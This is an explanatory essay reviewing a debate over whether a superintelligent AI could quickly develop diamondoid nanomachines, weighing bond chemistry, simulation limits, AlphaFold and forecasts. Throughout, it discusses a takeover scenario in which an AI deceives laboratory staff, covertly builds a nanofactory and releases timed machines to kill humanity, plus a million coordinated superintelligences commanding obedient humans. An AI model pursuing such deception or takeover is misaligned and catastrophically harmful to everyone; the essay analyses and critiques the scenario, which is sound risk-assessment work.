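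Chemists measure a bond's strength by the energy needed to break a mole of such bonds (about 6 × 10²³), in kilojoules per mole (kJ/mol). The thermal energy available at room temperature is about 2.5 kJ/mol, so a single van der Waals contact breaks all the time, while a covalent bond hardly ever does.

| Bond or force | Typical energy, kJ/mol | Role in a protein |
|---|---|---|
| Covalent | Hundreds (about 350 for carbon–carbon) | The whole chain, and disulfide bridges |
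| Ionic | 170–1,500 | Between charged side groups, where water weakens it a great deal |
| Hydrogen | About 10, or 17–38 by a higher estimate for protein sheets | Sheets, helices and parts of the final fold |
| Van der Waals | 0.4–4, sometimes less | Contacts between closely packed parts |

titotal counted the bonds in a diagram of a protein sheet and got roughly 90 per cent covalent and 10 per cent hydrogen. The objection to Yudkowsky's wording followed from this. Anyone who says that van der Waals forces "instead of" covalent bonds hold proteins together implies that the covalent bonds are absent or don't matter. titotal had already made the same complaint about the name "covalently bonded bacteria".

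Yudkowsky also picked the wrong weak force. skillissuer, the organic chemist who checked the article, thought that proteins stay folded in water mainly because of hydrogen bonds and the *hydrophobic effect*, the tendency of oily parts to cluster together away from water. The hydrophobic effect isn't strictly a bond. Yudkowsky later described the forces that determine a protein's strength as a hundred times weaker than the bonds in diamond. That is about right for van der Waals contacts, but hydrogen bonds are between 10 and 35 times weaker.

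Still, a protein's fold is fragile, and titotal's count of 90 per cent doesn't measure that fragility. One LessWrong commenter cited a difference in free energy of 21 to 63 kJ/mol between a typical protein's folded and unfolded states. Unfolding a whole protein, which stops it from functioning, can therefore take much less energy than breaking one carbon–carbon bond.

titotal also looked in *Engines of Creation* for the source of the argument and found nothing about van der Waals forces or covalent bonds. Drexler praised proteins there as a first step towards better machines, and noted only that biological materials are less durable than metal or diamond. A commenter replied that the proper place to look was *Nanosystems*, which has the physics and chemistry, and that titotal was fighting popularisations and tweets.

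### Weakest joints and Kevlar

Yudkowsky replied under the article that a structure is only as strong as its weakest link. A frame of steel beams joined at the corners with Scotch tape is only as strong as the tape. A diamond blade cuts skin because skin gives way at its weakest points, even though other bonds in skin are as strong as some of those in diamond. He said he was trying to give the general public a mechanical reason why flesh is weak, so that people wouldn't think of weakness as a mystical consequence of being alive.

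His rule is correct for parts joined end to end. Suppose a chain has 99 links that each take 350 kJ/mol to break and one that takes 10. Pulling on the ends puts the same force on every link, so the weak one breaks first, however strong the others are.

If a hundred of the weak bonds join two long strands side by side, each bond carries a share of the load. Pulling the strands apart all at once takes 100 × 10 = 1,000 kJ/mol, nearly three times the energy of one carbon–carbon bond, so a strand will probably snap before it slides free. The comparison is rough, because the force a bond can bear depends on how steeply its energy rises as it stretches, not just on the total energy. It also fails if something peels the strands apart one bond at a time, because each bond then carries the whole load.

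skillissuer worked through a real case in the discussion that followed when titotal posted the article on awful.systems, a forum with little patience for Yudkowsky. Kevlar, the fibre in bulletproof vests, consists of long covalent strands lying side by side. Each repeating unit makes four hydrogen bonds to its neighbours. skillissuer took about 473 kJ/mol for one covalent bond, using a bond in benzene as a stand-in, and 17 to 38 kJ/mol for each hydrogen bond. Between 13 and 28 hydrogen bonds then match one covalent bond, which takes at most seven units of the chain. Any overlap longer than that holds so well that the strand breaks first.

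This arrangement also lets Kevlar survive damage. If one strand breaks, its neighbours take over the load through the hydrogen bonds on either side. A strand on its own isn't much stronger than polyester. Collagen, which gives tendons their strength, and keratin, the material of horn and hair, work in a similar way, with continuous covalent strands and many weak bonds between them.

None of this contradicts Yudkowsky's rule, because the weakest joint in Kevlar is a covalent bond. He also made an exception to his comparison with tape and steel for "clever arrangements of mechanical advantage". But living things use such arrangements wherever they need to bear a load, so the exception covers most strong biological materials.

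### Strength, hardness and toughness

"Strong" meant several different things in this argument. *Strength* in engineering is the force per unit area a material can bear before it fails, measured in megapascals (newtons per square millimetre). It can differ between pulling and squeezing. *Hardness* is resistance to scratching and denting. *Toughness* is resistance to cracking, or roughly how much energy a material can absorb before it breaks. Diamond is close to the hardest material known, but it isn't very tough. A video titotal linked to shows someone shattering one with an ordinary hammer.

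In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, bhauth accused Yudkowsky of conflating these properties, and of confusing the strength of molecules with that of objects large enough to hold. Most crystals are far stronger in theory than in practice, because real crystals contain flaws from which cracks spread. Diamond films 6 millimetres wide and a quarter of a millimetre thick broke at 230 to 410 megapascals, which is about the same as the strength of ordinary structural steel or slightly lower.

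Biological materials do much better by this standard. bhauth pointed out that spider silk can have a higher tensile strength than steel, and that the load-bearing parts of wood can be stronger than steel for their weight. Yudkowsky had credited the strength of wood to lignin, but bhauth replied that it comes mostly from cellulose fibres, which the lignin surrounds. The forces that carry load from one fibre to the next are weak, but a thin fibre has so much surface that they add up to enough. Carbon fibre set in epoxy works on the same principle.

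Yudkowsky had also said that bone is stronger than wood because it has ionic bonds. According to bhauth, bone is stronger under compression but weaker than many woods under tension, and the two are about equally strong for the same dry mass.

A standard formula shows how much cracks matter. For a crack of depth *a* in a material of toughness *K*, and ignoring a factor for the crack's shape, the material fails at a stress of about

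σ = K / √(πa)

One commenter looked up the toughness of ordinary diamond and gave it as 2 MPa·√m. If the films had the same toughness, cracks about 8 to 24 microns deep would explain the strengths that bhauth quoted. Flaws of that size are quite believable in a film 250 microns thick.

But a machine the size of a bacterium, about one micron across, is too small to contain a crack that deep. With a flaw 10 nanometres deep, the same formula gives a strength of about 11,000 megapascals. The formula becomes unreliable as the flaw approaches the size of atoms, but small objects can clearly come much closer to their theoretical strength than large ones. The films are therefore poor evidence about the strength of machines this small.

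A commenter under bhauth's post made a related point about larger objects. Most materials are much weaker than their bonds would suggest, but a designer who could control structure at the nanoscale could stop cracks from spreading, much as evolution did in spider silk. Bond strength would then limit how strong the material could be. This is a good answer to bhauth, though it assumes a designer who can already build such materials.

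A physicist on LessWrong estimated that the best possible material would outperform bone, tooth and silk as claws or armour, but by less than a factor of ten. The physicist imagined this material as tiny interlocking pieces of diamond with sheets of graphene between them. Spider silk already comes fairly close to the strength its covalent bonds allow. If the physicist's estimate is right, Yudkowsky's hundredfold difference in bond strength greatly exaggerates the difference between the best materials of each kind.

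### What weak bonds are good for

titotal asked whether anyone would even want a machine with only covalent bonds. The tools that were supposed to place carbon on diamond had trouble because they held on too tightly. An enzyme grips its molecules with weak forces, helps them react and lets them go.

Kinesin, a protein that carries cargo along fibres inside nerve cells, depends on the same ability. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes it walking at up to 200 steps per second, with one "foot" holding on while the other moves forward. If a foot formed a covalent bond at each step, kinesin would have to break up to 200 of these bonds a second. The supplement cites kinesin to show how fast molecular machines can be, and kinesin is the kind of machine that Yudkowsky had compared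 to static cling.

Strong bonds also make repairs take more energy. skillissuer estimated that adding one amino acid to a protein takes about 4.2 molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, or roughly 290 kJ/mol. titotal gave a figure of about 5 electronvolts, or 480 kJ/mol, for placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. That is less than twice as much, but an amino acid contributes about eight atoms besides hydrogen, so diamond takes six or seven times as much energy per atom. Neither figure includes the energy needed to make the ingredients. Cells can break down their proteins at random and rebuild them before damage accumulates, but a diamond machine probably wouldn't have enough energy to replace its parts this way.

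Another of skillissuer's examples was the cell membrane, a double layer of fatty molecules about 5 nanometres thick. A living bacterium stores energy by keeping about 150 millivolts across it, a field of 30,000 volts per millimetre. The membrane can close up again after a puncture because it is liquid, whereas a stiff sheet of carbon would stay broken. Yudkowsky had claimed that stronger bonds would give higher power densities, but skillissuer doubted that it would be easy to find a material that stores energy this way better.

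A computational protein engineer commenting on the EA Forum, however, expected a protein-like molecule with covalent bonds in all the important places to work over a much wider range of temperatures, in many different solvents and perhaps even in a gas, which would be an advantage for a machine in the jet stream. skillissuer replied that such a molecule would be very hard to take apart and reuse. Both are probably right, and a sensible designer would use strong bonds in some places and weak ones in others, as living things do.

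### Corrections on both sides

Yudkowsky had written that human technology uses covalent and metallic bonds while biology sticks to ionic bonds and static cling. He agreed that this was "badly put because lignin", which has covalent links throughout, and said he would retire the sentence.

Yudkowsky also made a concession about bone. He had already admitted a qualm about it in his original comment, because the ionic bonds in bone are individually as strong as the bonds in diamond, and bone's weakness comes from irregularities. A LessWrong commenter then told him that diamond bears a steady load better but bone is tougher. Yudkowsky asked whether this meant that a diamond rod would break before a bone one under a sudden blow. He wrote that he hadn't expected that, and that if it was true, it changed his view of which metaphors he could fairly use.

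Diamond and bone are closer in toughness than the exchange suggests. The commenter who gave ordinary diamond a toughness of 2 gave bone 2 to 4, rising as high as 20 once a crack has started and the bone's structure deflects it. Laboratories have made special forms of diamond that reach more than 26. Diamond can therefore be tougher than bone if someone controls its structure, but the added toughness again comes from that structure rather than from stronger bonds.

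In a shorter exchange, a commenter argued that covalent links hold much of the body together, including the disulfide bridges in keratin, the protein in horn. Yudkowsky asked why horn is then weaker than diamond. The commenter replied that keratin has far fewer such links for its size. titotal answered by asking about silicon, which has the same crystal structure as diamond and is also covalently bonded throughout, but is much weaker because bonds between larger atoms are usually weaker.

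titotal made more changes than Yudkowsky did, though mostly to the wording. The original summary had said that covalent bonds come first in holding proteins together and hydrogen bonds second. titotal called this muddled and replaced it with a description of each level of the structure. The article also gained a note that Yudkowsky denied having meant what his words implied, and a list of the quotations ranked from most to least wrong. The last of these said only that the forces holding proteins together are much weaker than covalent bonds. titotal judged it defensible, and would not have written the article if Yudkowsky had said nothing else.

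The revised article printed skillissuer's fact check in full, including the parts that contradicted titotal. skillissuer broadly agreed with the article but thought that counting bonds was not a meaningful measure. They also thought Yudkowsky was right that some proteins keep their shape mostly through noncovalent forces.

titotal also suggested a different comparison, in which a protein is a steel wire that someone has folded up and fastened with glue, welds and bits of string. Yudkowsky answered that a more complicated metaphor added nothing to an explanation of how people would die, and he doubted that titotal could write anything that worked for a general audience. titotal then offered a version in two sentences. Proteins are long chains that fold up, with a variety of forces pinning them in place, some of them weak. Drexler's machines could instead consist of dense crystals with strictly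 covalent bonds and no weak links. That keeps the contrast Yudkowsky wanted.

### Whether titotal had attacked a straw man

The argument then turned to whether Yudkowsky had ever made the mistake. In *titotal's Quick takes*, titotal (2023) complained on 9 December about the downvotes on the article and wrote that "fact checking should take precedence over fandoms". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied within two hours that the article was inaccurate and had "strawmanned people extensively", which offended titotal.

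Habryka argued that the meaning of "held together" depends on the level being discussed. Covalent bonds hold the atoms of a protein together, while weaker forces mostly hold one protein to another and keep each in its shape. The covalent bonds inside proteins had seemed so obvious to Habryka that he hadn't imagined anyone might read Yudkowsky as denying them. A reader who saw only the article would think Yudkowsky had made an error in high-school biology.

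titotal accepted that a speaker may choose a level, provided the audience knows which one. None of the quotations specified it. Without its covalent bonds a protein would collapse into nothing, whereas a protein that has lost its weaker bonds often folds back into the same shape. titotal did concede one overstatement, the claim that anybody with a background in chemistry or biology would immediately dismiss the phrase "covalently bonded equivalents".

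They also disagreed about ribosomes, which Yudkowsky had called "general assemblers". titotal objected that a ribosome only links amino acids into proteins. Habryka compared this to saying that a computer processor only reads instructions and returns results, since proteins go on to make nearly everything else in a cell. That defends Yudkowsky's description of cells fairly well, but it doesn't show that proteins can make diamond, which his scenario requires.

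Other people in the thread mostly discussed how a listener would understand the claim. Nick K. thought the claim had one reasonable interpretation and one absurd one, and that titotal had attacked the absurd one. Rebecca, who described herself as a member of the public and not a scientist, replied that she had taken Yudkowsky to mean the absurd one. Nick K. said that in that case titotal should have criticized the claim as easy to misunderstand. Elizabeth suggested Yudkowsky could have said "shaped by" instead of "held together by". She thought the quotations fitted someone who understood the chemistry and worded it badly, but they also gave her the impression that he underestimated nature.

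Elizabeth's reading seems the most likely. Yudkowsky's long reply mentions the sulphur bonds inside proteins, and the sentence that titotal found defensible correctly states the point Yudkowsky says he was always making. But Rebecca belongs to the audience Yudkowsky was trying to reach, and she came away with a false belief, so titotal had found a real fault. The introduction on awful.systems, which called this "one of the dumbest and most obviously false claims" Yudkowsky had ever made, makes titotal's claim to have acted in good faith harder to accept.

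### What strength has to do with killing people

Several commenters wondered why stronger bonds would matter. One, under bhauth's post, couldn't see why an economy of nanobots would need such strong materials. The commenter asked whether Yudkowsky was imagining solar collectors on diamond stalks taller than the trees, and argued that the machines could eat the trees and then collect sunlight from the ground. The commenter did think covalent structures would be useful at high temperatures, where ordinary proteins fall apart.

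Others replied that strength matters in combat, in flight and in reaching orbit. One compared the advantage to that of a modern fighter jet, which can shoot down twenty previous-generation opponents for each loss. Someone else observed that people already make very strong materials and still can't kill everyone with them. Fighter jets and robot soldiers have little to do with item 2, where the weapon is germ-sized and already in the blood.

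In his own answer, Yudkowsky wrote that designed machines a micron across could kill where bacteria can't, because they could more easily "rip apart human cell membranes or white blood cells". Static cling holds those membranes and cells together, he argued, while the limit on a designed machine's strength is closer to that of diamond.

His claim about membranes is well supported. The fatty molecules in a membrane have no covalent bonds to one another and stay together mainly because they tend to avoid water. titotal's facts about protein chains don't change this. But an attacker doesn't need diamond to break something that weak. Many bacteria make protein toxins that punch holes in cell membranes, and some white blood cells kill infected cells in much the same way. titotal's commenters added that claws cut flesh and parasites burrow through it using only ordinary biological materials.

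A hard machine would more plausibly have an advantage in defence. White blood cells swallow germs and break them down with enzymes and corrosive chemicals, which would do very little to a dense covalent solid. Asbestos fibres also resist being broken down, and can stay in the lungs for life. This toughness would help the machines hide in the blood until the timer ran out, as item 2 requires. But asbestos takes decades to kill, so being indigestible isn't enough to make something kill quickly.

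Strong bonds also don't explain how billions of machines would strike in the same second. The machines would need a way to reach everybody, a reliable clock, a fast means of killing and enough energy to carry it out. skillissuer thought the biggest problem was probably the lack of an explanation for where the energy would come from. The machines in item 2 run on sunlight, which barely reaches the inside of a body, so they would have to bring stored energy or live off the blood as bacteria do.

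Another commenter suggested that Yudkowsky drop the materials science and talk about engineered pandemics, which people find easier to believe. He answered that pandemics couldn't replace it in his argument, because they wouldn't give an AI the manufacturing it needs to do without people. His example was algae that an AI had repurposed to build computing hardware. So even in Yudkowsky's argument, stronger machines were least necessary for killing people. He needed the machines to be able to build things, and a material's breaking strength is a very poor guide to that.

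## How quickly an AI could develop such machines

In item 2, the AI orders some proteins and soon has a working nanofactory. This depends on premise 3, that an AI could design the machines without long experimentation. People on both sides put dates or probabilities on this, but "could it be done?" meant at least three different things in their exchanges:

- whether such a machine is possible at all
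- whether human scientists could build one this century
- whether a superintelligence could build one within a few years, without anyone noticing

titotal's article was mostly about human scientists, while Kokotajlo wanted to know about superintelligences. Some of their apparent disagreement comes from this. Someone can consistently believe that people would need until 2100 and that a superintelligence would need three years.

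### Sixty years at the current pace

titotal guessed that, at the 2023 rate of research, molecular nanotechnology would take at least 60 years to develop, if it happened at all. Even this pessimistic guess leaves room for human scientists to succeed this century, as early as 2083.

Progress at the time was also very slow. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) found only a few small non-profit organisations explicitly working on the subject, and little explicit attention from academics. Slow progress in a field with so few people working on it is weak evidence about what a large, well-funded effort could do, with or without AI.

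titotal did consider whether AI might speed things up, but only over the next decade or so and on the assumption that no intelligence explosion would occur, meaning no runaway process of AI improving AI. Under those conditions, titotal expected modest gains. If the Nanofactory Collaboration had started in 2023, faster programs would have given it slightly more accurate results and perhaps a few more papers. It might also have had time to study silicon as well as diamond, and so found something that experimenters could use. This was a shrewd guess, because silicon is where researchers later managed to place carbon.

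Laboratory work was a bigger obstacle. An AI learning the board game Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, whereas a good quantum simulation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. In the laboratory, somebody also has to order parts, wait for them, prepare samples and maintain the equipment. Much of the work is finding out why the last experiment failed, and titotal remarked that no AI could yet work out that a labmate had been contaminating the samples. Moriarty spent most of his ten months with diamond on problems of this kind.

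### Forecasts that failed

Nanotechnology enthusiasts had expected the technology much sooner. In *Wired* magazine in 1993, Drexler predicted devices of molecular size around 2015, according to Elon University's collection of old predictions. He also predicted that a pocket-sized computer would by then match a million 1993 supercomputers, but a good phone in 2015 was roughly as powerful as one of those supercomputers.

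In a 1999 essay, written when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky forecast that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, examined the forecast in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, which argues that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's opinions on AI risk special weight. The essay's reasoning is much the same as that of item 2. Yudkowsky wrote that laboratories could already turn any DNA sequence into a protein, so "100K of information from the future" could specify a protein that would build a device that would give people nanotechnology overnight. In item 2, a superintelligence supplies that information instead of a time machine.

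Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to be deadly. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post built around real quotations, reproduces a message in which he gave humanity no more than a 30 per cent chance of surviving. He expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and thought it could come as early as 2003. AI was supposed to arrive first and prevent this. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) therefore set 2010 as the target date for a self-improving AI, though he preferred 2005.

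In a 1999 message, *The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky gives an hour-by-hour timetable in which an assembler "quietly reproduces throughout Earth's atmosphere" at 11 in the morning, though in this version the machines are benign. The Singularity, his term for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, spreads across the planet at two in the afternoon. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* recounts that he still expected great speed in 2008, when he suggested in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that once an AI had nanotechnology, economic output might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude (twenty factors of ten) in little more than a week.

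Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked bad predictions and that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. One commenter compared the exercise to digging up somebody's school essays. Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Another commenter replied that disowning a prediction doesn't remove it from a person's record.

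Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast was about what people would do without superintelligence, so its failure doesn't directly refute item 2. It does suggest that he underestimated how hard the engineering is. Harder engineering would probably take a superintelligence longer too, though nobody can say how much longer.

### What a computer can work out in advance

An AI could skip much of the laboratory work if it could simulate its machines accurately enough. titotal had explained in an earlier article why such simulations are difficult, using the example of electrons in a crystal. Physicists have known the governing equation, the Schrödinger equation, since 1926. But each electron affects all the others, so an exact calculation has to track every combination of their positions. If the computer divides space into K points along each of three dimensions, describing N electrons takes about K³ᴺ numbers.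 For 28 electrons and only ten points in each direction, that is 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore use approximations. titotal compared two of them on the *band gap*, the range of energies that electrons in a solid cannot have, which determines, for example, the colour of an LED. The running time of the faster one, a simple form of density functional theory, grows as N³, while that of the more accurate one grows as N⁴. titotal assumed that the faster method takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core machine and ignored other differences between the two.

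| Electrons | Cheaper method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | About 17 hours | About 2 years |
| 10,000 | About 2 years | About 19,000 years |

Even the more accurate method gets the band gap of diamond wrong by 8 per cent. titotal argued that nothing guarantees a practical shortcut, and asked how people who had never studied quantum chemistry could be so sure that a superintelligence would find one. But titotal couldn't rule out large gains from machine learning.

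A commenter under the LessWrong copy of the 2023 article had more direct experience, having founded and run a company that was trying to develop molecular nanotechnology. The commenter said that laboratory results were hard to match with simulations that took days or weeks, and that reliable predictions for diamond would need methods whose running time grows as the seventh power of the number of electrons. Doubling the electrons would multiply the time by 128. Faster methods can have errors larger than the energy differences that decide where an atom ends up. Such an error may explain why the germanium tool usually released its carbon on silicon, against the calculated odds.

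The founder exaggerated in saying that helium was the largest thing anyone could simulate with such a method. Chemists use such methods on molecules with dozens of atoms. But a tool, its cargo and a piece of the surface make a considerably larger system, so the objection still holds.

Another participant in the debate, replying to a similar argument elsewhere, thought it overstated how much detailed simulation was needed. Researchers can check a method that takes little computation against a more demanding one on small examples, then use the simpler method on larger systems. They also don't need to simulate a whole machine electron by electron. Chip designers study the physics of a single transistor in detail, then use a much simpler description of it when they design a circuit with millions.

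The founder partly agreed. Large, rigid parts that move slowly can be designed with fast, approximate methods, and AI could help a great deal with that. The hard part is the chemistry of making them, which the founder expected to take "years of hard-won lab work", whether a person or an AI did the thinking.

### Measurements nobody has made

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* makes a related argument that would apply even if computers were much faster. An experienced engineer can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time, because manufacturers have already tested every component and published how it behaves. Nobody has a catalogue of tested parts for nanomachines. An AI would therefore need a good laboratory to run precisely specified experiments, build prototypes and report in detail how they failed.

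The post concedes that a superintelligence could learn from less data than people need, but argues that it would still need some. It also argues that the AI probably couldn't hide this research inside harmless projects, because most of what it needed to know would be specific to nanomachines. In that case, the AI's operators could choose to delay it for years and use the time to study and correct it. According to the post, the delay would last only as long as the operators cooperated and no one else built the machines.

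A commenter imagined ten thousand brilliant scientists trying to design a nanofactory. They would have perfect memories and a billion years to think, but no useful experiments and only 10³⁰ computer operations for simulations. The commenter guessed that they had about a 40 per cent chance of success. The nanotechnology founder thought they had none, and compared the problem to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. The scientists could think about it for a billion years and still not know.

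The finger example isn't quite fair, because the number of fingers has no effect on the scientists' evidence, whereas an untried machine's behaviour depends on the same physical laws as millions of existing measurements. The real disagreement is over how much can be learned about the machine from those measurements.

A respondent to the one-shot post drew a comparison with the study of the sun. Someone in the 1500s might have said that people would never know what the sun was made of, because they couldn't go there and take a sample. People later found out by analysing sunlight, but to interpret it they needed laboratory measurements of the light that different elements emit when heated. The example shows that a clever reasoner can replace an impossible experiment with an easier one, not that they can do without experiments.

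The respondent had other reasons to think a better reasoner would need fewer experiments. It would make fewer logical mistakes and notice patterns that people had missed in old data. It could choose designs that are unusually easy to predict, since it needs only one working design. It could also build many tests into a single plan instead of waiting for each result before planning the next. Still, the respondent would not have bet at even odds on whether an AI could build nanobots without first running experiments, but if forced to choose, would have bet that it could.

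The post's author answered that even 10,000 parallel attempts would probably fail without feedback, because the information needed doesn't exist yet. Running attempts in parallel saves time only if a person or instrument can detect which ones worked.

### AlphaFold

Yudkowsky thought he had seen this kind of scepticism fail before. In a comment under the one-shot post, he wrote that people had told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence might not solve protein folding, which he had considered the hardest step towards nanotechnology. He had claimed only that an AI could pick special proteins that fold predictably, which was less than claiming it could predict the shapes of natural ones. AlphaFold 2, which was far from superintelligent, then predicted the shapes of natural proteins. He thought the post's reasoning would have led its author to call AlphaFold impossible.

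AlphaFold is a good counterexample to the inference that a problem is intractable because it is hard to calculate exactly. It predicts a protein's finished shape using learned regularities that connect sequences with shapes, without solving the Schrödinger equation or following the protein as it folds. The founder's argument about N⁷ would have looked equally discouraging if someone had applied it to proteins.

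AlphaFold learned from a public collection of well over a hundred thousand protein structures that experimenters had determined over about half a century. It got more out of this data than people could, but its example also suggests that a lot of laboratory work may have to come first. No comparable collection existed for diamond tools or the parts of a nanofactory.

Knowing a protein's shape also doesn't tell a designer everything about what it will do. In the earlier article, titotal made this objection to item 2 by listing what the AI would have to model accurately: how to fool the people who ran the laboratory, how to design the first nanofactory from proteins, how to make that factory build a second one, how to get the second to make a weapon, and how the weapon would spread and kill. titotal thought the deception was easy enough but doubted that an AI could design the first factory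 with almost no experiments. If the factory had to take electrical instructions, for example, the designer would have to predict its electrical properties as well as its shape.

AlphaFold settled the objection that Yudkowsky mentioned in item 2. It left open whether an AI could design a set of proteins that work together as a factory, and it was irrelevant to whether such a factory could make anything like diamond.

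### A million superintelligences

Kokotajlo agreed with titotal that ordinary human science probably wouldn't produce atomically precise manufacturing within our lifetimes, but he wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. He thought that if they needed ten years, they would probably have found a better way to take over by then.

He proposed starting with an absurdly favourable case and asking whether a galactic empire of superintelligences could build a nanofactory in a million years, if the laws of physics allowed one. He answered "of course", and titotal called it almost certain. He then suggested reducing the resources to a solar system, a planet and finally a million superintelligences with a few years, and asking at each step whether they were still enough.

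Kokotajlo and titotal divided the necessary resources into clever ideas, experiments and computing power, and neither expected ideas to be the limit. Kokotajlo thought a million superintelligences would have plenty of ideas, but couldn't decide whether experimental data or computing power would run out first. titotal expected experiments to be the limit for an AI working in secret.

Kokotajlo's argument rests on how little anyone knows about the amount of research needed. It might be ten times what people have done so far, or ten billion times. Suppose the answer is equally likely to fall anywhere across ten factors of ten above the human effort to date. If the superintelligences can add five factors of ten in a few years, they have a 50 per cent chance of success. If they can add only two, because they have plenty of researchers but too few microscopes, they have a 20 per cent chance. The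 result therefore depends heavily on which resource is scarce.

| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| Is a self-copying diamondoid nanofactory possible in principle? | About 80% | 0–10% |
| Is something better than ordinary life possible in any material? | 95%, for a general-purpose nanofactory far more impressive and programmable than life | Above 95%, for something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria and viruses |
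| How would human researchers do at the 2023 pace? | Probably not within our lifetimes | At least 60 years, if ever |
| Could a million superintelligences do it within a few years? | About 50% | Probably not; no figure |
| Will anyone see a very powerful nanofactory-like thing? | About 50% | No figure |
| Will it consist of diamondoid? | About 5% | No figure, but guessed not |
| Will a million superintelligences exist by 2030? | Probably | "A very wild claim" |

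The two figures of about 95 per cent are for different machines, so they don't show agreement. A microbe that grows twice as fast as any natural one might fit titotal's description, but it certainly wouldn't fit Kokotajlo's, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky's scenario requires.

Kokotajlo's numbers for diamondoid, 80 per cent and 5 per cent, are compatible because one is about what can exist and the other is about what somebody would build first. He admitted that he had made up the 50 per cent, and said that, as far as he could tell, titotal had done the same. That seems fair, since the figures record what each of them believed rather than the result of a calculation.

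titotal then posed a dilemma. If the AI relies on people in a laboratory, it works at human speed and won't finish in a few years. If it wants to do without them, it first has to build a specialised automated laboratory, which would itself need people and probably more than a few years. The AI couldn't use nanotechnology to build the laboratory, since it wouldn't have any yet.

Kokotajlo disagreed on both points. He argued that human workers needn't slow things down much if they do only the physical work and the AIs do all the thinking. He also thought the million superintelligences might build an automated laboratory in less than a year, or in a couple of years, if they had "an obedient human nation of servants".

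The obedient nation changed the argument considerably. titotal asked whether any of these people would tip someone off, and why an AI that could control minds would need nanotechnology. Kokotajlo put off answering to keep to the main point. A day earlier, he had written that he hadn't said the work would be covert, and that secrecy would probably make it significantly harder. In item 2, however, nobody is supposed to know that the AI is building anything. An AI that openly commands a country has already gained much of the power that the nanofactory was meant to provide.

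They also disagreed about whether a million superintelligences would cooperate. titotal expected some to betray the plan in return for favours from humanity. Kokotajlo had in mind a million copies of one superintelligence, made as soon as it existed. Copies are more likely to want the same things than separately trained systems are, but they could still compete if each cared mainly about its own survival.

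Kokotajlo then asked whether titotal would still be more than 75 per cent confident of failure if the million did cooperate and had their obedient nation. The exchange ended there. titotal had guessed "no" to an earlier version of the question but never gave a figure.

Ben Snodin, who keeps a database of material on risks from advanced nanotechnology, took a position between them. He expected molecular nanotechnology to come relatively late among the technologies that advanced AI would bring, because it is so hard, but thought it might still arrive quite soon if AI sped everything up enormously. His view is compatible with most of what both men wrote.

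### What has changed since 2023

Progress in protein design has favored Yudkowsky's side. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins and to two of AlphaFold's creators for predicting the shapes of existing ones. In 2025 researchers published BindCraft, a free program that designs proteins to stick to chosen targets. On average, nearly half of its designs worked in the laboratory. Protein designers can choose unusually stable and predictable proteins, which Yudkowsky said in 2008 an AI would do.

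Even with a success rate of about half, a single mail order of proteins would be unlikely to produce a working factory. If the factory needed ten different proteins and each had a 46 per cent chance of working, all ten would work at the first attempt about one time in 2,000. The AI could order ten versions of each, which would give it about a 98 per cent chance of having at least one working version of every protein, but someone would then have to test the hundred proteins to find the ones that worked. Sticking to a target is also much easier for a protein than working as part of a machine.

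Simulation has improved in ways that weaken some of the critics' arguments. In May 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released more than 100 million quantum calculations on molecules. AI models trained on such data can approximate the same calculations thousands of times faster, but, as titotal had pointed out, this doesn't make them more accurate than the calculations they imitate. In June 2025, however, Microsoft announced a machine-learned version of density functional theory that predicted the energies of small molecules to within about 0.04 electronvolts. It was trained on a more accurate kind of calculation that takes more computing power.

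The nanotechnology founder had said that without new experiments nobody would know which approximations to trust. Microsoft's result shows that computationally intensive calculations can partly replace such experiments, as the founder's opponents had argued. It doesn't show that the method works for a strained tool pulling away from a diamond surface, a much larger and less familiar system than a small molecule.

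The founder was also wrong about the state of the field. When somebody suggested that an AI could email a laboratory for the data it needed, the founder answered that there was "literally no one doing the relevant research". The company in Ottawa had been doing it for years, publishing mostly patents. Its researchers can now place carbon on silicon, which slightly weakens titotal's estimate of 60 years. But they took many years to get that far, and a better arrangement of the microscope finally helped them do it. This supports the critics' view that progress depends on equipment as well as ideas.

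titotal's description of what AI could do for a physicist has aged worst. In 2023, the main benefits were a little faster coding and help with "bureaucratic applications". By late 2026, AI agents write and run whole programs, plan experiments and look for the reasons why something failed. An AI that could find out about Bob's contaminated samples no longer seems far-fetched, provided it can get measurements from the laboratory.

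Kokotajlo's claim about 2030 also looks much less wild than it did. To dispute it, titotal cited the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate of a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2036. Cotra had raised that estimate to about 35 per cent in 2022, a year before the exchange. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. Later that year he was saying "around 2030", close to what he had told titotal. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so the forecast remains untested, but it is no longer a fringe opinion.

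Automated laboratories have developed more unevenly. In late 2023 researchers at Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days, but outside chemists disputed whether any of them were new. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting the AI model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory. The combined system tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent, though people still handled the reagents. Mixing liquids is far easier to automate than preparing a diamond surface or operating a microscope at 4 kelvin, although the system at Oak Ridge shows that AI can take over some of the microscope work.

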